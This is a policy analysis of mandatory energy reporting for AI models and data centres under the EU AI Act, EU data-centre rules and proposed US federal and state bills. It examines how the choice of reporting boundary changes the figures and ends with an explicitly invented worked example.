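Since August 2025, the AI Act has required companies that place a new general-purpose model (one that can perform many different tasks) on the EU market to keep a technical file on it. Under Annex XI, the file must include training compute, training time and the model's "known or estimated energy consumption". A developer that does not know the energy use may estimate it from the computing resources used. For a model the size of Grok 4, such an estimate ranged from 0.38 to 0.64 billion kWh when only the assumed utilisation varied.

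The Act does not define which energy use to attribute to a model. The Commission's Code of Practice, a voluntary compliance guide published in July 2025, includes a form for the technical file. Developers enter training energy in megawatt-hours and describe how they measured or estimated it. For inference, they enter the number of operations needed for a benchmark task instead of the energy, because energy use also depends on the hardware and how the operator runs the model.

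The form therefore largely lets the developer decide what counts as training. The developer of Olmo 3 could enter 1,950 megawatt-hours for the final runs or 12,300 for the whole project, and either figure would be accurate if the description matched. However, the Act exempts developers of open-source models like Olmo 3 from keeping the file unless the models pose systemic risk.

Reporting inference as computation also omits much of what determines its energy use. A busy server uses far less energy per token than a mostly idle one, although the model performs about the same number of operations per token. A regulator with only the benchmark figure could not tell whether a service was busy or mostly idle.

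The Act lets the Commission specify how developers must measure compute and energy, so that their files can be compared. The existing rule for counting compute is meant to identify models with systemic risk, and it excludes most experiments.

Most of the large Western developers signed the Code in 2025. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, which does not contain the form. Both still have to keep a technical file, but they can use another format.

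The Commission's AI Office and national authorities can request the file. Businesses that build products on a model receive a separate set of documents, which need not include the model's energy use. The public learns very little about compute. The Commission must publish a list of models with systemic risk. Being listed usually means that a model's developer used more than 10²⁵ FLOP, but the listing doesn't show how much more.

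Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers have until August 2027 to comply for models that were on the market before August 2, 2025, including Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025. The amendments the Commission proposed in November 2025 mainly concerned other parts of the Act, such as the timetable for high-risk AI systems.

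### Reports on European data centres

The EU also collects energy data from data centres, whether or not they run AI. According to the European Commission, the 2023 Energy Efficiency Directive introduced public reporting for sites with a power demand above 500 kW. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1364* (2024) then set common items for the reports, including the energy used by the whole site and by its computing equipment.

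Operators report through a national scheme or, if their country has none, directly to an EU database. A summary by the law firm DLA Piper, *EU Commission proposes new data centre sustainability rating label*, gives deadlines of September 15, 2024, for the first report and May 15 for every later year. The database publishes aggregated figures. Operators must also publish information about their own sites but may withhold trade secrets.

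A site's total includes cooling, idle machines and every computation performed there. This avoids having to decide which servers belong to a chatbot, but nobody can work out AI's energy use from the total. An operator could move half of a data centre's servers from video storage to AI and report the same electricity use as before.

### The proposed European label

In September 2026, the EU proposed a public labelling system for data centres, similar to the labels on refrigerators, to be followed by minimum performance standards (Holt, 2026, *The EU Will Force Data Centers To Disclose Their Energy And Water Use*). Under a draft from July, the EU database would generate a label for each site every year, starting by August 15, 2027, according to *Sustainability labelling for European data centres*, a summary by the law firm Linklaters (2026). Defence sites would be exempt, while sites below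 500 kW or still under construction could take part voluntarily.

The label would grade each site from A to G on PUE and on water use. The limits for PUE come from the European Commission's *Annexes to the Delegated Act supplementing Directive (EU) 2023/1791* (2026), and did not change in the July draft:

| Class | PUE |
|---|---|
| A | up to 1.15 |
| B | above 1.15, up to 1.25 |
| C | above 1.25, up to 1.35 |
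| D | above 1.35, up to 1.5 |
| E | above 1.5, up to 1.7 |
| F | above 1.7, up to 1.9 |
| G | above 1.9 |

A data centre with Google's average PUE of 1.09 would be in class A, and one with the industry average of about 1.56 would be in class E. Because PUE is a ratio, a data centre can be in the same class as one a hundred times larger.

The grade can fall even when a site saves energy. Suppose a site uses 100 units of energy for computing and 20 for cooling and other overhead, which gives a PUE of 1.20. If the operator installs more efficient servers that need 75 units and the overhead stays the same, total energy use falls by 21%. But the PUE rises to 1.27, and the site drops from class B to class C.

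The July draft also lets operators subtract the energy they use to raise waste heat to a useful temperature when calculating PUE, for instance before sending the heat to a district heating network. A site with 100 units of computing energy and 30 of overhead has a PUE of 1.30. If 6 of those 30 units go to upgrading heat, the PUE falls to 1.24 and the grade improves from C to B.

Another change moves the measurement point for computing energy from the power distribution unit to the server rack. If power is lost between the two points, this should worsen PUE values, although Linklaters expects them to improve. For example, if a site uses 124 units of energy in total, of which 100 reach the distribution unit and 98 reach the racks, its PUE rises from 1.24 to 1.27.

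The label would also show where a site's energy comes from. Operators could use certificates from any electricity market zone connected to their own, even if the electricity was generated at a different time from when they used it. A French data centre could cover its night-time consumption with certificates from Spanish solar panels. A separate, stricter indicator would require recently built power sources and time matching, much like the American hydrogen rules.

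EU member states and the European Parliament can still scrutinise the draft. The Commission would have to review the scheme by the end of 2028, when it could add indicators for the computing equipment itself and some auditing of the reported figures.

### The American survey

The United States has no comparable system for collecting energy data from data centres. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, a government research centre, estimates that US data centres used about 176 billion kWh in 2023, or 4.4% of the country's electricity (Congressional Research Service, *Data Centers and Their Energy Consumption*, 2026). It projects a share of 6.7% to 12% in 2028 (Maksimov, *Information Is Power*, 2026).

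On November 27, 2026, the US Energy Information Administration (EIA) proposed an annual survey, Form EIA-872, of every data centre whose computing equipment has a design capacity of at least 1 MW. Voltgrid News' *EIA Proposes Data Center Energy Survey* (2026) summarises the Federal Register notice. The agency estimates that 1,400 respondents would spend a total of 12,200 hours and about $1.16 million a year on the form, or roughly nine hours and $830 per response.

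The notice describes the subject as energy consumption and "energy-related physical and operational characteristics" but does not list the questions. Voluntary trials give some idea of what they might be. In March 2026, the EIA (2026) identified 196 companies with data centres in Texas, Washington state and the area around Washington, DC, and planned to ask each about at least one site. In a letter to Senator Elizabeth Warren, the EIA's administrator listed topics including annual electricity use, on-site generation, cooling, PUE and server measurements (EIA, 2026). If the final form is similar, its boundary will include a site's operation but not the manufacture of its equipment.

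The agency would count a whole building or a clearly separate part of one, including power and cooling. It would also count a campus of several buildings that share power and cooling, according to the Taiwanese outlet 商傳媒 (2026), in *美國擬普查資料中心用電 規模逾 1 百萬瓦設施全納管*.

The EIA would publish only aggregated results, because it would collect the data under a law that keeps statistical responses confidential. Grid planners could see how much electricity data centres use across the country, but a town could not look up how much a nearby data centre uses.

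It is less clear whether companies would have to answer. The administrator's April 9 letter set out a plan for a mandatory national survey after a second round of trials, but the November notice does not state that the survey is mandatory. The public can comment until January 26, 2027, and the agency intends to run the survey later that year, with questions about 2026.

### Reports from utilities

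Congress has also approved an energy permitting bill, known as BAAJA, under which data would be collected from electricity suppliers instead of data centres. The bill would require the EIA to add computing sites to Form 861, its annual survey of electric utilities, 商傳媒 reports. Congress sent it to President Trump at the start of December, according to *Congress Approves Bipartisan Energy Permitting Bill, Sends Measure to Trump* (Patel, 2026).

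Utilities already meter their customers, so such reports need little new measurement. But a utility's meter records only the electricity a site takes from the grid. If a data centre takes 60 MW from the grid and generates another 40 MW with its own gas turbines, the meter misses 40% of its electricity use.

Regulators are collecting other data to protect the grid. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission has approved a plan for utilities to list customers that use 50 MW or more in a register of large loads. The plan includes PJM, the grid that serves much of the eastern United States. The body that sets reliability standards for North American grids has proposed rules for computing sites of the same size connected at more than 100 kilovolts. Both are meant to prevent overloads, so they focus on how much power a site can draw at once, not on how much energy an AI model uses.

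### Senator Warner's bill

The most detailed proposal for electricity reporting is Senator Mark Warner's U.S. Senate bill S. 5054, the *Data Center Tax Accountability and Disclosure Act of 2026*. It would cover data centres with a power demand of 25 MW or more, regardless of what they compute. It would exclude sites used only by the federal government, and the White House budget office would decide how far the rules apply to sites that the government shares with private customers.

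Each operator would report every year on:

- electricity for each month, and the highest demand of the year
- the share of electricity from each type of on-site generation
- PUE, calculated by an international standard
- greenhouse gas emissions from energy use
- long-term contracts for electricity
- backup power, including hours of use, stored fuel and emissions

Monthly data that included peak demand would show more about a site's effect on the grid than an annual total. Two sites that each use 219 million kWh in a year both average 25 MW, but one might run steadily while the other sometimes draws 60 MW.

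Warner's bill would have operators report the electricity "contracted for or consumed" each month, which could undermine the comparison because the two amounts can differ widely. A site with a contract for a constant 100 MW could take 72 million kWh in a 30-day month, but it would consume only 43.2 million if it drew an average of 60 MW. The bill does not specify which figure to report, although the Department of Energy and the EPA could do so in the regulations they would have to write within 180 days.

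The bill requires operators to calculate emissions from energy use but does not specify whether contracts for clean power count. Counting these contracts reduces the emissions for Google's TPU v6e from 366 to 135 grams per kWh.

The two agencies would publish the reports, and the bill contains no general exception for trade secrets. States could collect the reports themselves and pass them on. The bill would also override confidentiality agreements that prevent a utility or local government from disclosing the required data. Officials could request the same information from the utility and compare its records with the operator's figures.

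An operator that negligently failed to report could face a penalty of up to $50,000 a day, or about $18 million a year. The limit would be $100,000 a day for knowingly failing to report or knowingly submitting a misleading report.

The bill would require each calendar year's report by December 31 of the following year, so the public might not see the electricity use for a given January until almost two years later. For new sites, it would also require an estimate at least 180 days before opening, when local officials may still be planning how to supply the power.

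### The AI Environmental Impacts Act

Senator Markey's S. 4727 (H.R. 9183 in the House) has the widest scope of the American proposals. It provides for annual reports from data centres and a study of AI's whole life cycle, and sets different boundaries for each.

The U.S. Senate bill would give the EPA one year to complete a study of AI that covers the extraction of raw materials, the manufacture and transport of hardware, the development and use of models, the operation of data centres and electronic waste. The agency would also forecast how AI's impacts might change over the next two, five and ten years. The study would be close to a full life-cycle assessment, but for AI as a whole rather than for individual companies. The section on the study does not give the EPA any new power to obtain figures from chipmakers, many of which manufacture outside the United States.

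Operators of AI data centres above 50 MW would report annually. Their energy data would include electricity use, PUE, energy reuse, and power from the grid, on-site generation and backup systems. Their hardware data would mainly cover electronic waste.

The amount of waste is a poor guide to the energy used in manufacturing. An operator that discards ten tonnes of servers reports ten tonnes, however much energy went into making them. The waste also appears years after manufacturing. If accelerators installed in 2027 last six years, they would enter the waste figures in about 2033.

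The EPA might be able to close part of this gap. The bill refers to the "full range of environmental impacts" of data centres, and the agency could add other positive and negative impacts to the required contents. It is open to interpretation whether that would allow the agency to require figures for mining and manufacture.

Operators would also report "carbon intensity per task", the only item in these American bills that resembles a functional unit. The bill does not define a task, which could be a chatbot answer that uses 0.3 Wh or an agent's work that uses 150 Wh. Many operators could not calculate the figure anyway, because a company that rents space and power to AI developers can meter their electricity but does not know how many tasks their models perform.

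A consortium of companies, researchers, civil society groups, local governments and Native American tribes would help identify the measurements and methods the reports need. The bill sets no deadline for the EPA to finish the reporting requirements. The 1974 net energy law also set no deadline for completing any analysis.

The EPA would publish the reports as far as practicable but could withhold trade secrets. Its power to fine is weaker than in Warner's bill. The agency would first seek corrective action, and could impose a penalty only if it had received no report six months after the due date. The clause provides no penalty for an operator that submits an incomplete report on time. The Senate referred the bill to its environment committee in June 2026.

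### Other American proposals

The Clean Cloud Act would set a much lower threshold, requiring annual reports from data centres and cryptocurrency mines with more than 100 kW of installed computing power, and from the utilities that serve them. According to congress.wiki, the reports would go to the EPA and the EIA and cover electricity use, on-site generation and supply contracts. Officials could check the operators' figures against the utilities' figures. The House version had made no progress since its introduction in November 2025.

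Some state legislators have proposed more frequent reports. One bill in Caltech's *Annotated state legislation on data center reporting* would require data centre owners to send figures to a state energy commission every month. The bill's threshold is 500 kW of computing capacity, the same as the EU's.

The state bill defines water usage effectiveness as a site's total water use divided by the water used by its computing equipment, while the EU draft defines it as litres of water per kWh of computing energy. A figure of 0.5 would be in the middle of the EU draft's scale but impossible under the bill's definition, because a whole site cannot use less water than the equipment inside it.

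A 2025 California bill, AB 222, proposed disclosure of the energy used to develop individual AI models. SB 53, the state's frontier AI law from the same year, uses compute only to decide which developers it covers. A developer has to estimate whether a model used more than 10²⁶ operations, including later fine-tuning, but the law does not require it to publish the number of operations or the energy used.

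### How thresholds determine who reports

The thresholds range from 100 kW to 50 MW, a factor of 500, and they measure different things. The next table shows how much electricity a site exactly at each threshold would use in a year at constant full power. Where the threshold applies to computing equipment, the last column excludes cooling and other overhead.

| Rule | Threshold | What it measures | Electricity per year |
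|---|---|---|---|
| Clean Cloud Act | 100 kW | Installed computing equipment | 0.9 million kWh |
| EU reporting and label | 500 kW | Installed computing equipment | 4.4 million kWh |
| Form EIA-872 | 1 MW | Computing equipment, by design | 8.8 million kWh |
| S. 5054 | 25 MW | Power demand of the data centre | 219 million kWh |
| S. 4727 | 50 MW | Rated capacity or peak load of the site | 438 million kWh |

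A threshold based on the whole site's power covers some sites that the same threshold for computing equipment alone would miss. For example, a data centre with 45 MW of computing equipment and a PUE of 1.2 at peak load draws 54 MW. S. 4727 would cover it, but a rule for sites with more than 50 MW of computing equipment would not.

The bills also differ in how they treat neighbouring buildings. S. 4727 combines facilities on connected sites, so three adjoining AI buildings of 20 MW each would count as one 60 MW site. Warner's bill has a lower threshold, 25 MW, but no such rule. If officials treated the buildings as separate data centres, none would have to report.

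Traditional data centres draw 10 to 25 MW, so the Senate bills would leave out most of them. A high threshold suits a law about the largest AI sites, but it works less well for AI that companies run on many small sites or for a training project like Olmo 3. Spread over a year, that project's 12.3 million kWh would average only 1.4 MW, so it would appear in a report only if the chips were in a much larger data centre.

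### Energy that the rules leave out

Even if every proposal in the first table took effect, the reports would cover some parts of AI's life cycle only within a larger total and would omit others.

| Part of the life cycle | In the AI Act's file | In data-centre reports |
|---|---|---|
| Mining and chip manufacture | No | No; only in the one-time study under S. 4727 |
| Constructing the data centre | No | No |
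| Experiments and failed runs | Depends on the developer's method | Only within the site's total |
| Final training run | Yes | Only within the site's total |
| Inference | As computation, not energy | Only within the site's total; S. 4727 adds carbon per task |
| Idle machines and cooling | Depends on the developer's method | Yes |
| Internet connections and user devices | No | No |
| Disposal of hardware | No | As waste under S. 4727, not as energy |

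Manufacturing is probably the largest item that the rules omit entirely. It adds only a few percent to an accelerator's energy use but a much larger share to its carbon emissions, especially when the accelerator runs on clean electricity.

General climate reporting laws can cover some of those emissions. California's SB 253, passed in 2023, applies to companies that do business in the state and have more than $1 billion in annual revenue. It scheduled reports on supply chain emissions to begin in 2027. A cloud company would include emissions from manufacturing the accelerators it buys, but it would combine them with emissions from its other purchases in a single total, measured in tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent instead of kWh.

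The missing breakdown between training, experiments and inference affects much more energy. For example, a hypothetical company trains a model in Texas on chips made in Taiwan, and serves European customers from a data centre in Ireland. The Texan site draws an average of 150 MW, or 1.3 billion kWh a year, and the final training run uses 480 million kWh of that. The Irish site draws an average of 40 MW, or 350 million kWh a year.

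Under the rules now in force, the company would include the 480 million kWh in its file for the AI Act, because the Act applies to models sold in the EU wherever the developer trained them. The company would also report the Irish site's total to the European database. No rule would require a figure for the other 830 million kWh used in Texas or for the factory in Taiwan.

If Warner's bill became law, the public could also see the Texan site's total of 1.3 billion kWh. But the training figure would remain in a file that only European regulators can request, so outsiders could not subtract it from that total. Even the regulators could not tell how much of the remaining 830 million kWh went to failed experiments and how much to customers' questions, because neither the file nor the site's report has to list the two separately.

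## Does sensitivity to the boundary undermine mandatory reporting or support it?

Counting the whole Olmo 3 project instead of only its final training runs multiplies the reported energy by six, although the developers used the same electricity either way. Opponents of mandatory reporting can reasonably question how informative such a figure is. Supporters can answer that companies already publish similar figures, choose the boundary themselves, and withhold the data others would need to convert a figure from one boundary to another.

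A company's energy total is still informative if the company explains what it counted. Sensitivity to the boundary is a bigger problem for rankings, labels and legal limits, because a different boundary can change which product ranks first or which company breaks the law.

### Misleading figures

A company that counts only its accelerators can report less energy per answer than a competitor that counts its whole data centre, even if the first company's service uses more. A buyer who picked the lower published number would get the less efficient service. A law that required such figures without fixing a boundary could make this worse, since buyers may trust an official number more than a company's own claim.

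But misleading figures also spread when no law requires reporting. In October 2023 the data scientist Alex de Vries estimated that a ChatGPT request used about 3 Wh, ten times as much as a Google search. The origin of this estimate is uncertain. Luccioni and colleagues trace it to a remark by John Hennessy, the chairman of Google's parent company, that an exchange with a language model probably cost ten times as much as a keyword search. Hennessy had no connection to OpenAI, and the figure of 0.3 Wh for a search came from a 2009 Google blog post. Maksimov, who writes for the policy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, attributes the 3 Wh to very high assumptions about the model, the length of the text and the power of the chips.

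Luccioni and colleagues then examined 100 news articles that Google News listed for "ChatGPT energy consumption" in April 2025. Of these, 53 gave the 3 Wh figure or the comparison with a search, and 22 gave another precise figure. Only five called for caution or more transparency.

*AB 222* (2025), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's May analysis of an energy disclosure bill, also repeated the comparison with a Google search. It gave 140 Wh as the energy for a 100-word email written by AI, more than 400 times the 0.34 Wh that Sam Altman gave for an average query the following month. Disclosure might have replaced the kind of estimates that the committee had to use to judge the bill.

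Disclosing what a figure covers does not prevent its misuse. To illustrate the growth of web search since 2009, Ebert and colleagues multiplied Google's 0.24 Wh for a median Gemini prompt by 5 trillion searches a year and reported a sixfold increase in energy. The increase is fivefold by their numbers. The calculation also treats the median chatbot prompt as an average search, although they acknowledge that not every search uses Gemini. Readers can spot the second problem because Google published what its figure covers, but they cannot check Altman's 0.34 Wh in the same way.

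### Moving energy outside the boundary

A company can also lower its reported energy use without saving any energy. Suppose a developer uses 100 million kWh a year in its own data centres and then moves 60% of the work to rented machines. If the law counts only data centres that the developer owns, its reported total falls to 40 million kWh. The developer could also lower the total by buying synthetic data from a supplier instead of generating it, or by training its models abroad. Ebert and colleagues warn that companies may place their computing in countries with weaker disclosure rules while serving users everywhere.

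How easily a company can keep energy use out of the reported total depends on who must report. If the operator of every large data centre has to report, a company can't avoid the rule by renting machines, but it can by moving the work abroad. The EU AI Act's rule on training energy still applies if the work moves abroad, although a developer might leave out the energy used to produce data it bought from a supplier.

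The EIA estimates that its proposed survey would cost about $830 to complete, so companies are unlikely to relocate a data centre to avoid it. The news outlet CalMatters reports that energy prices, land and local rules determine where data centres go. A more realistic risk is that companies will change their contracts or accounting. Voluntary reports carry the same risk, and companies can also change the boundary of those reports from one year to the next.

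### False precision and changing technology

A single number can make an uncertain estimate look exact. AI21 Labs avoided this in 2024 by publishing ranges for the energy and emissions of training, according to *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), an annual assessment of how much AI developers disclose. The company reported that training used 6 × 10²³ FLOP and 570,000 to 760,000 kWh, and emitted 2 to 300 tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent. The top of the energy range is a third higher than the bottom, but the top of the emissions range is 150 times the bottom.

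Even this imprecise disclosure can help outsiders check and improve their estimates for developers that publish only training compute. It implies that the chips performed 0.22 to 0.29 × 10¹² operations per joule, close to the 0.3 × 10¹² estimated for Grok 4.

A fixed boundary can also become outdated. The California bill, AB 222, originally covered the energy used to develop a model but not the energy used to run it. Its sponsor agreed in May 2025 to add the energy used to run models, as part of the committee's amendments. A law limited to the final training run would leave out even more. Ebert and colleagues cite an estimate that final runs made up only 5.7% of OpenAI's spending on computation in 2024.

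Updating a boundary makes results from different years harder to compare. The transparency index's average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40.7 in 2025, but for 2025 the researchers rewrote the indicators, added companies such as Alibaba and xAI, and collected the information themselves for six of the 13 companies. Greater secrecy probably explains only part of the fall. AI21 Labs is a clearer case of greater secrecy, since by 2025 it no longer disclosed the compute, energy and emissions figures it had given a year earlier.

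### How little companies disclose

Without a legal requirement, most developers disclose very little about energy. Luccioni and colleagues studied 754 notable AI models released between 2010 and early 2025. The share with published energy or emissions figures peaked at 10% in 2022, and some of those were estimates rather than measurements. By early 2025, most new models came with neither these figures nor enough information for outsiders to estimate them.

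People mostly use models with no environmental disclosure. Luccioni and colleagues also looked at OpenRouter, which gives software developers access to many language models. In May 2025, 84% of the tokens it handled went through models with no such disclosure, and 2% through models whose developers had published energy or emissions figures. These shares exclude people who use ChatGPT or Gemini directly, but neither OpenAI nor Google had published how much energy it used to train its current models.

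Ten of the 13 companies in the 2025 transparency index disclosed nothing about the energy, carbon or water used to build their main models: AI21 Labs, Alibaba, Amazon, Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Midjourney, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI (Stanford University, 2025). The other three were IBM, Meta and Writer. Google is on the list despite publishing a figure for Gemini prompts because the index counts disclosures about building a model, not running it.

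Competition does not seem to be correcting this. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all scored in the middle of the index. Wan and colleagues suggest that large companies want to avoid a very low rank but gain little from a high one. IBM scored 95 out of 100, so at least one company that sells mainly to businesses can disclose extensively, though a frontier developer might still be at a disadvantage if it did the same.

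### Data that only companies have

To convert a figure from one boundary to another, a reader needs its components. Google published the energy of each layer separately, so a reader can choose the figure for the accelerators alone or for the whole system. OpenAI published only a total, so nobody outside the company can convert it.

Sensitivity to the boundary is a good reason to distrust a single total, but it also makes the missing details more valuable. Maksimov describes estimates of 3, 0.3 and 0.24 Wh per query as each "methodologically defensible" but not comparable. Operators have the data that would help, such as how busy their machines are and how they are split between training and inference. Maksimov cites a 2024 review of 13 major operators, which found that only Google had published the electricity use of its AI hardware. Only Meta and Apple regularly reported data-centre electricity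 separately from the rest of the company.

TechNet, a technology trade group that opposed AB 222, argued that isolating the energy used for AI training is difficult because data centres also do other work. That is true for a landlord that rents space to hundreds of customers, but a developer usually knows which chips it used and for how long. The developers of Olmo 3 and Moshi used such records to separate experiments from final runs. Dividing the energy used by cooling and idle machines among jobs still requires a convention, which a law can set, although it would still depend on developers' records.

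### What the first European reports collected

A reporting law does not guarantee usable data. *How Big Tech wrote secrecy into EU law* (Schmidt and Joyner, 2026) states that only 36% of the data centres that should have reported in the first EU round did so, about 770 sites. The European Commission considered only 80% of the reported data accurate and reliable.

Those figures imply that roughly 1,370 sites did not report, but the exact number is uncertain because the total number of sites is partly an estimate. The European Commission's *Assessment of the energy performance and sustainability of data centres in EU* (2025), a study by EY and two research institutes, compared the reports with an estimated number of data centres in each country. Its sources included a commercial directory in which operators mostly submit their own listings.

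If the missing sites used as much energy on average as the others, the true total would be 2.8 times the reported one. The missing sites may well be smaller, which would reduce the gap. The table compares this gap with others in AI's energy accounts.

| Difference | Cause | Factor |
|---|---|---|
| Including manufacture, for an A100 in Iowa used for two years | Boundary | 1.06 |
| Counting Google's whole serving system instead of accelerators | Boundary | 1.7 |
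| Including EU data centres that did not report, if similar to the rest | Missing data | 2.8 |
| Counting all of Olmo 3's development instead of final runs | Boundary | 6.3 |
| Highest and lowest plausible training compute for Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Missing data | 9 |

For data centres and chatbot answers, missing information can matter more than the choice of boundary. For training, the boundary can matter about as much as missing information, so a law that requires reporting of training energy without specifying whether experiments count leaves a serious gap. AB 222 covered the total energy used to develop a model, which suggests that experiments would count, but it did not list them.

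The two technical studies that followed the first European reports recommended common standards and clearer requirements, according to *The Fallacy of Sustainable Generative AI* (2026). Those changes could make the reports more consistent, but they would not by themselves make the missing operators report. Similarly, a clear boundary alone would not have made the US government carry out the net energy analysis that Congress required in 1974.

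### Trade secrets and security

Most industry objections concern confidentiality, security and cost, not the boundary. The Los Angeles Business Federation argued that AB 222 would expose proprietary information, especially at data centres that serve many customers. TechNet and other trade groups warned that the data could let competitors deduce trade secrets and could help hackers or foreign adversaries. They said a similar bill in Virginia had failed because of national security concerns.

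The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection found little evidence for these claims. It noted that Google had disclosed the total energy used to train its large language models in 2022 and 2023 without any apparent competitive harm. It also found no official record that security concerns had stopped the Virginia bill, which its author had withdrawn. But the committee suggested that competitors could probably estimate training energy from companies' overall electricity figures. The bill would add little if they could do this accurately, but estimates for Grok 4 range from 0.38 to 6.6 billion kWh depending on utilisation and experiments, which suggests that they cannot.

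Ebert and colleagues argue that competitors could not infer a company's technical choices from its energy figures, because consumption depends on model design, batching, cooling and many other factors at once. This is convincing for technical secrets but less so for costs. If a company reported using 500 million kWh to produce a trillion answers a year, a competitor could calculate an average of 0.5 Wh per answer, or about 0.004 cents of electricity at 8 cents per kWh. An annual energy total without the number of answers would reveal less but also be less useful to customers. Luccioni and colleagues reply more generally that food companies compete despite having to list their ingredients.

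The California bill stalled in the state Senate's appropriations process in 2025. Governor Gavin Newsom also vetoed a separate bill on data centres' water use, citing its uncertain effects on businesses and their customers. Dan Diorio of the Data Center Coalition, an industry group, told CalMatters that new requirements should apply to all large electricity users, not just data centres. That objection is reasonable for grid planning, since a factory can strain the grid too, but it does not apply to figures for training or inference, which factories do not have.

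### The dispute over secrecy in Europe

In Europe, the main dispute is over who can see the data. Microsoft and the trade association DigitalEurope proposed in early 2024 that information about individual data centres should be confidential, and the Commission adopted a nearly identical clause, according to Schmidt and Joyner. AFP's *EU denies bowing to tech lobby on data centre green impact* (2026) reports that the Commission denies copying the text word for word and says confidentiality was always part of its proposal. Microsoft says it supports greater transparency but wants to protect confidential business information.

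Ten legal scholars told Schmidt and Joyner that the clause could violate EU transparency rules. Several pointed to the Aarhus Convention, a treaty on public access to environmental information. AlgorithmWatch's *Copy, paste, govern* argues that the clause also contradicts the directive it is meant to implement. In May 2026, 35 members of the European Parliament asked the Commission to remove the clause (Joyner and Schmidt, 2026, *MEPs demand Commission scrap ‘unlawful’ secrecy on data centre environmental footprint*).

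People close to the Commission gave Schmidt and Joyner a practical reason for secrecy: operators might stop reporting if the public could see each site's data. Yet most operators failed to report even with the confidentiality clause in force, though participation might have been lower still without it.

The industry is open to some kinds of public measurement. DIGITALEUROPE (2025) welcomed the second technical study, on the planned rating scheme, and commented on its indicators. The scheme would publish a few scores for each site and keep most of the underlying data confidential. Outsiders would see the number most sensitive to the boundary but not the data they need to check it.

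### How people respond to an energy label

Klesel and Messer (2026) tested whether an energy label changes which AI model people choose in *Good for the Planet, Bad for Me?*. They offered 365 people in the United Kingdom a choice between two fictional models, one with five stars for performance and one with three. A randomly chosen group of 173 also saw energy grades modelled on the EU's appliance label, an F for the five-star model and a B for the three-star model. The other 192 saw only the stars.

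| | Without energy label | With energy label |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the three-star model | 4.7% | 39.3% |
| Chose the five-star model | 95.3% | 60.7% |

The label had a larger effect on people with stronger environmental attitudes. Its effect was also much larger than such measures usually produce. Klesel and Messer cite research in which telling households how their energy use compared with their neighbours' reduced it by about 2%. Participants had little to lose when choosing a model in a ten-minute paid experiment, so the effect would probably be smaller among people who rely on AI for their work.

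Both options ran the same model, GPT-4o mini, but among people who saw the label, those who chose the B-rated option were less satisfied and rated its quality lower. Klesel and Messer interpret this as a placebo effect, in which people experience worse performance because they expect it. The evidence for this effect is weaker than the evidence on choice because participants selected their own model, and those who picked the efficient one may have differed in other ways.

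The researchers also looked for moral licensing, in which people who make one environmentally friendly choice then feel free to use more energy. They found no significant difference in the number or length of prompts. But the study had little chance of detecting a small difference, so it does not rule one out.

The grades were false, since both options used the same model, yet about a third of participants switched because of the label. A label with a badly chosen boundary could therefore steer people as effectively as an accurate one.

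### Totals, grades and limits

Suppose a company reports 100 million kWh and an auditor finds that it left out 10 million kWh used by idle machines. A researcher can simply correct the total to 110 million. But if the law sets a limit of 105 million, the same correction puts the company in violation. A small boundary change can also move a product from one grade to another, which gives the company a financial reason to argue for the narrower boundary.

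This makes boundary sensitivity a much better argument against premature labels and limits than against reporting. Ebert and colleagues want a mandatory energy score for AI models, based on standard tasks and identical hardware. The score would make models easier to compare, but a model that scores well in the test may use more energy in an underused data centre. A buyer choosing a commercial service needs to know both the model's score and how much energy the service uses in practice.

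### Grid planning, buyer choice and climate accounting

Grid planners have the least trouble with the boundary because they do not need to decide whether to count experiments toward a model's energy use or how many years a chip will last. They need to know how much electricity a site draws, when it draws it, and any generation it can switch to.

Maksimov describes how 60 data centres in Virginia disconnected from the grid after voltage fluctuations and switched to their own generators. Grid operators had to reduce power plants' output quickly to avoid wider blackouts. Training AI models can also make a data centre's demand rise or fall sharply in less than a second. An annual energy total would not show either problem. Planners therefore need more detailed data than most of the proposed laws would collect, but within a narrower boundary than a life-cycle assessment uses.

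The history of American energy statistics shows that mandatory reporting with such a boundary can last. During the oil crisis of the 1970s, the government relied on voluntary reports from energy companies and could not tell how severe the shortage was. In response, Congress created an agency in 1974 to collect data from companies, and in 1976 set up the office that became the EIA. The net energy requirement of 1974 had little effect, but the EIA still publishes the country's main energy statistics. Counting fuel and electricity requires far fewer disputed choices than tracing every input to a power plant.

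Boundary sensitivity matters most to buyers, who need figures with the same boundary and functional unit to compare models. A site's total does not help them choose between two models. Ebert and colleagues note that a data centre running efficient search software and one running reasoning models could report the same emissions despite very different impacts per query. Even a carefully measured figure per answer can mislead a buyer who plans to use an agent.

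Climate accounting needs the widest boundary because manufacturing makes up a larger share of emissions than of energy use. The results also depend on how companies count clean electricity. The first European reports gave an average renewable share of 87%, according to the International Institute of Refrigeration's *Renewables represent 87% of energy consumption in EU data centres*. Operators can raise this share with certificates, so it does not measure the electricity mix that physically reached the sites. Luccioni and colleagues want companies to use the average emissions of the local grid instead. If companies also disclosed how many kWh they used in each place, others could calculate emissions by either method.

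## How could a reporting rule deal with the choice of boundary?

Grid planners, buyers and climate accountants need different boundaries, so no single energy total will suit all of them. Lawmakers could still prescribe one boundary for every company. They could instead require a core figure and let companies add to it, or require companies to report each component separately so that readers can add up the ones they need.

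### A worked report

The figures in this example are invented. A developer trains and runs one model for a year on rented machines and divides the energy use into nine lines. The columns show which lines count under each of three boundaries.

| Million kWh (invented) | Narrow | Middle | Wide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final training run | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Inference, 200 billion chat answers | 60 | 60 | 60 |
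| Inference, 10 billion reasoning answers | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Inference, 2 billion agent tasks | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| Idle capacity | – | 100 | 100 |
| Facility overhead for the lines above | – | 100 | 100 |
| Experiments and failed runs | – | – | 300 |
| Facility overhead for experiments | – | – | 60 |
| Embodied energy, five-year life | – | – | 40 |
| Total | 400 | 600 | 1,000 |

The wide total is 2.5 times the narrow one, although the developer used the same energy in every column. Facility overhead is based on an assumed PUE of 1.2. Making the machines took 200 million kWh, which the developer spreads evenly over an assumed life of five years. If the machines lasted only two years, the embodied line would rise to 100 million kWh, and the wide total would rise by 6% to 1,060 million.

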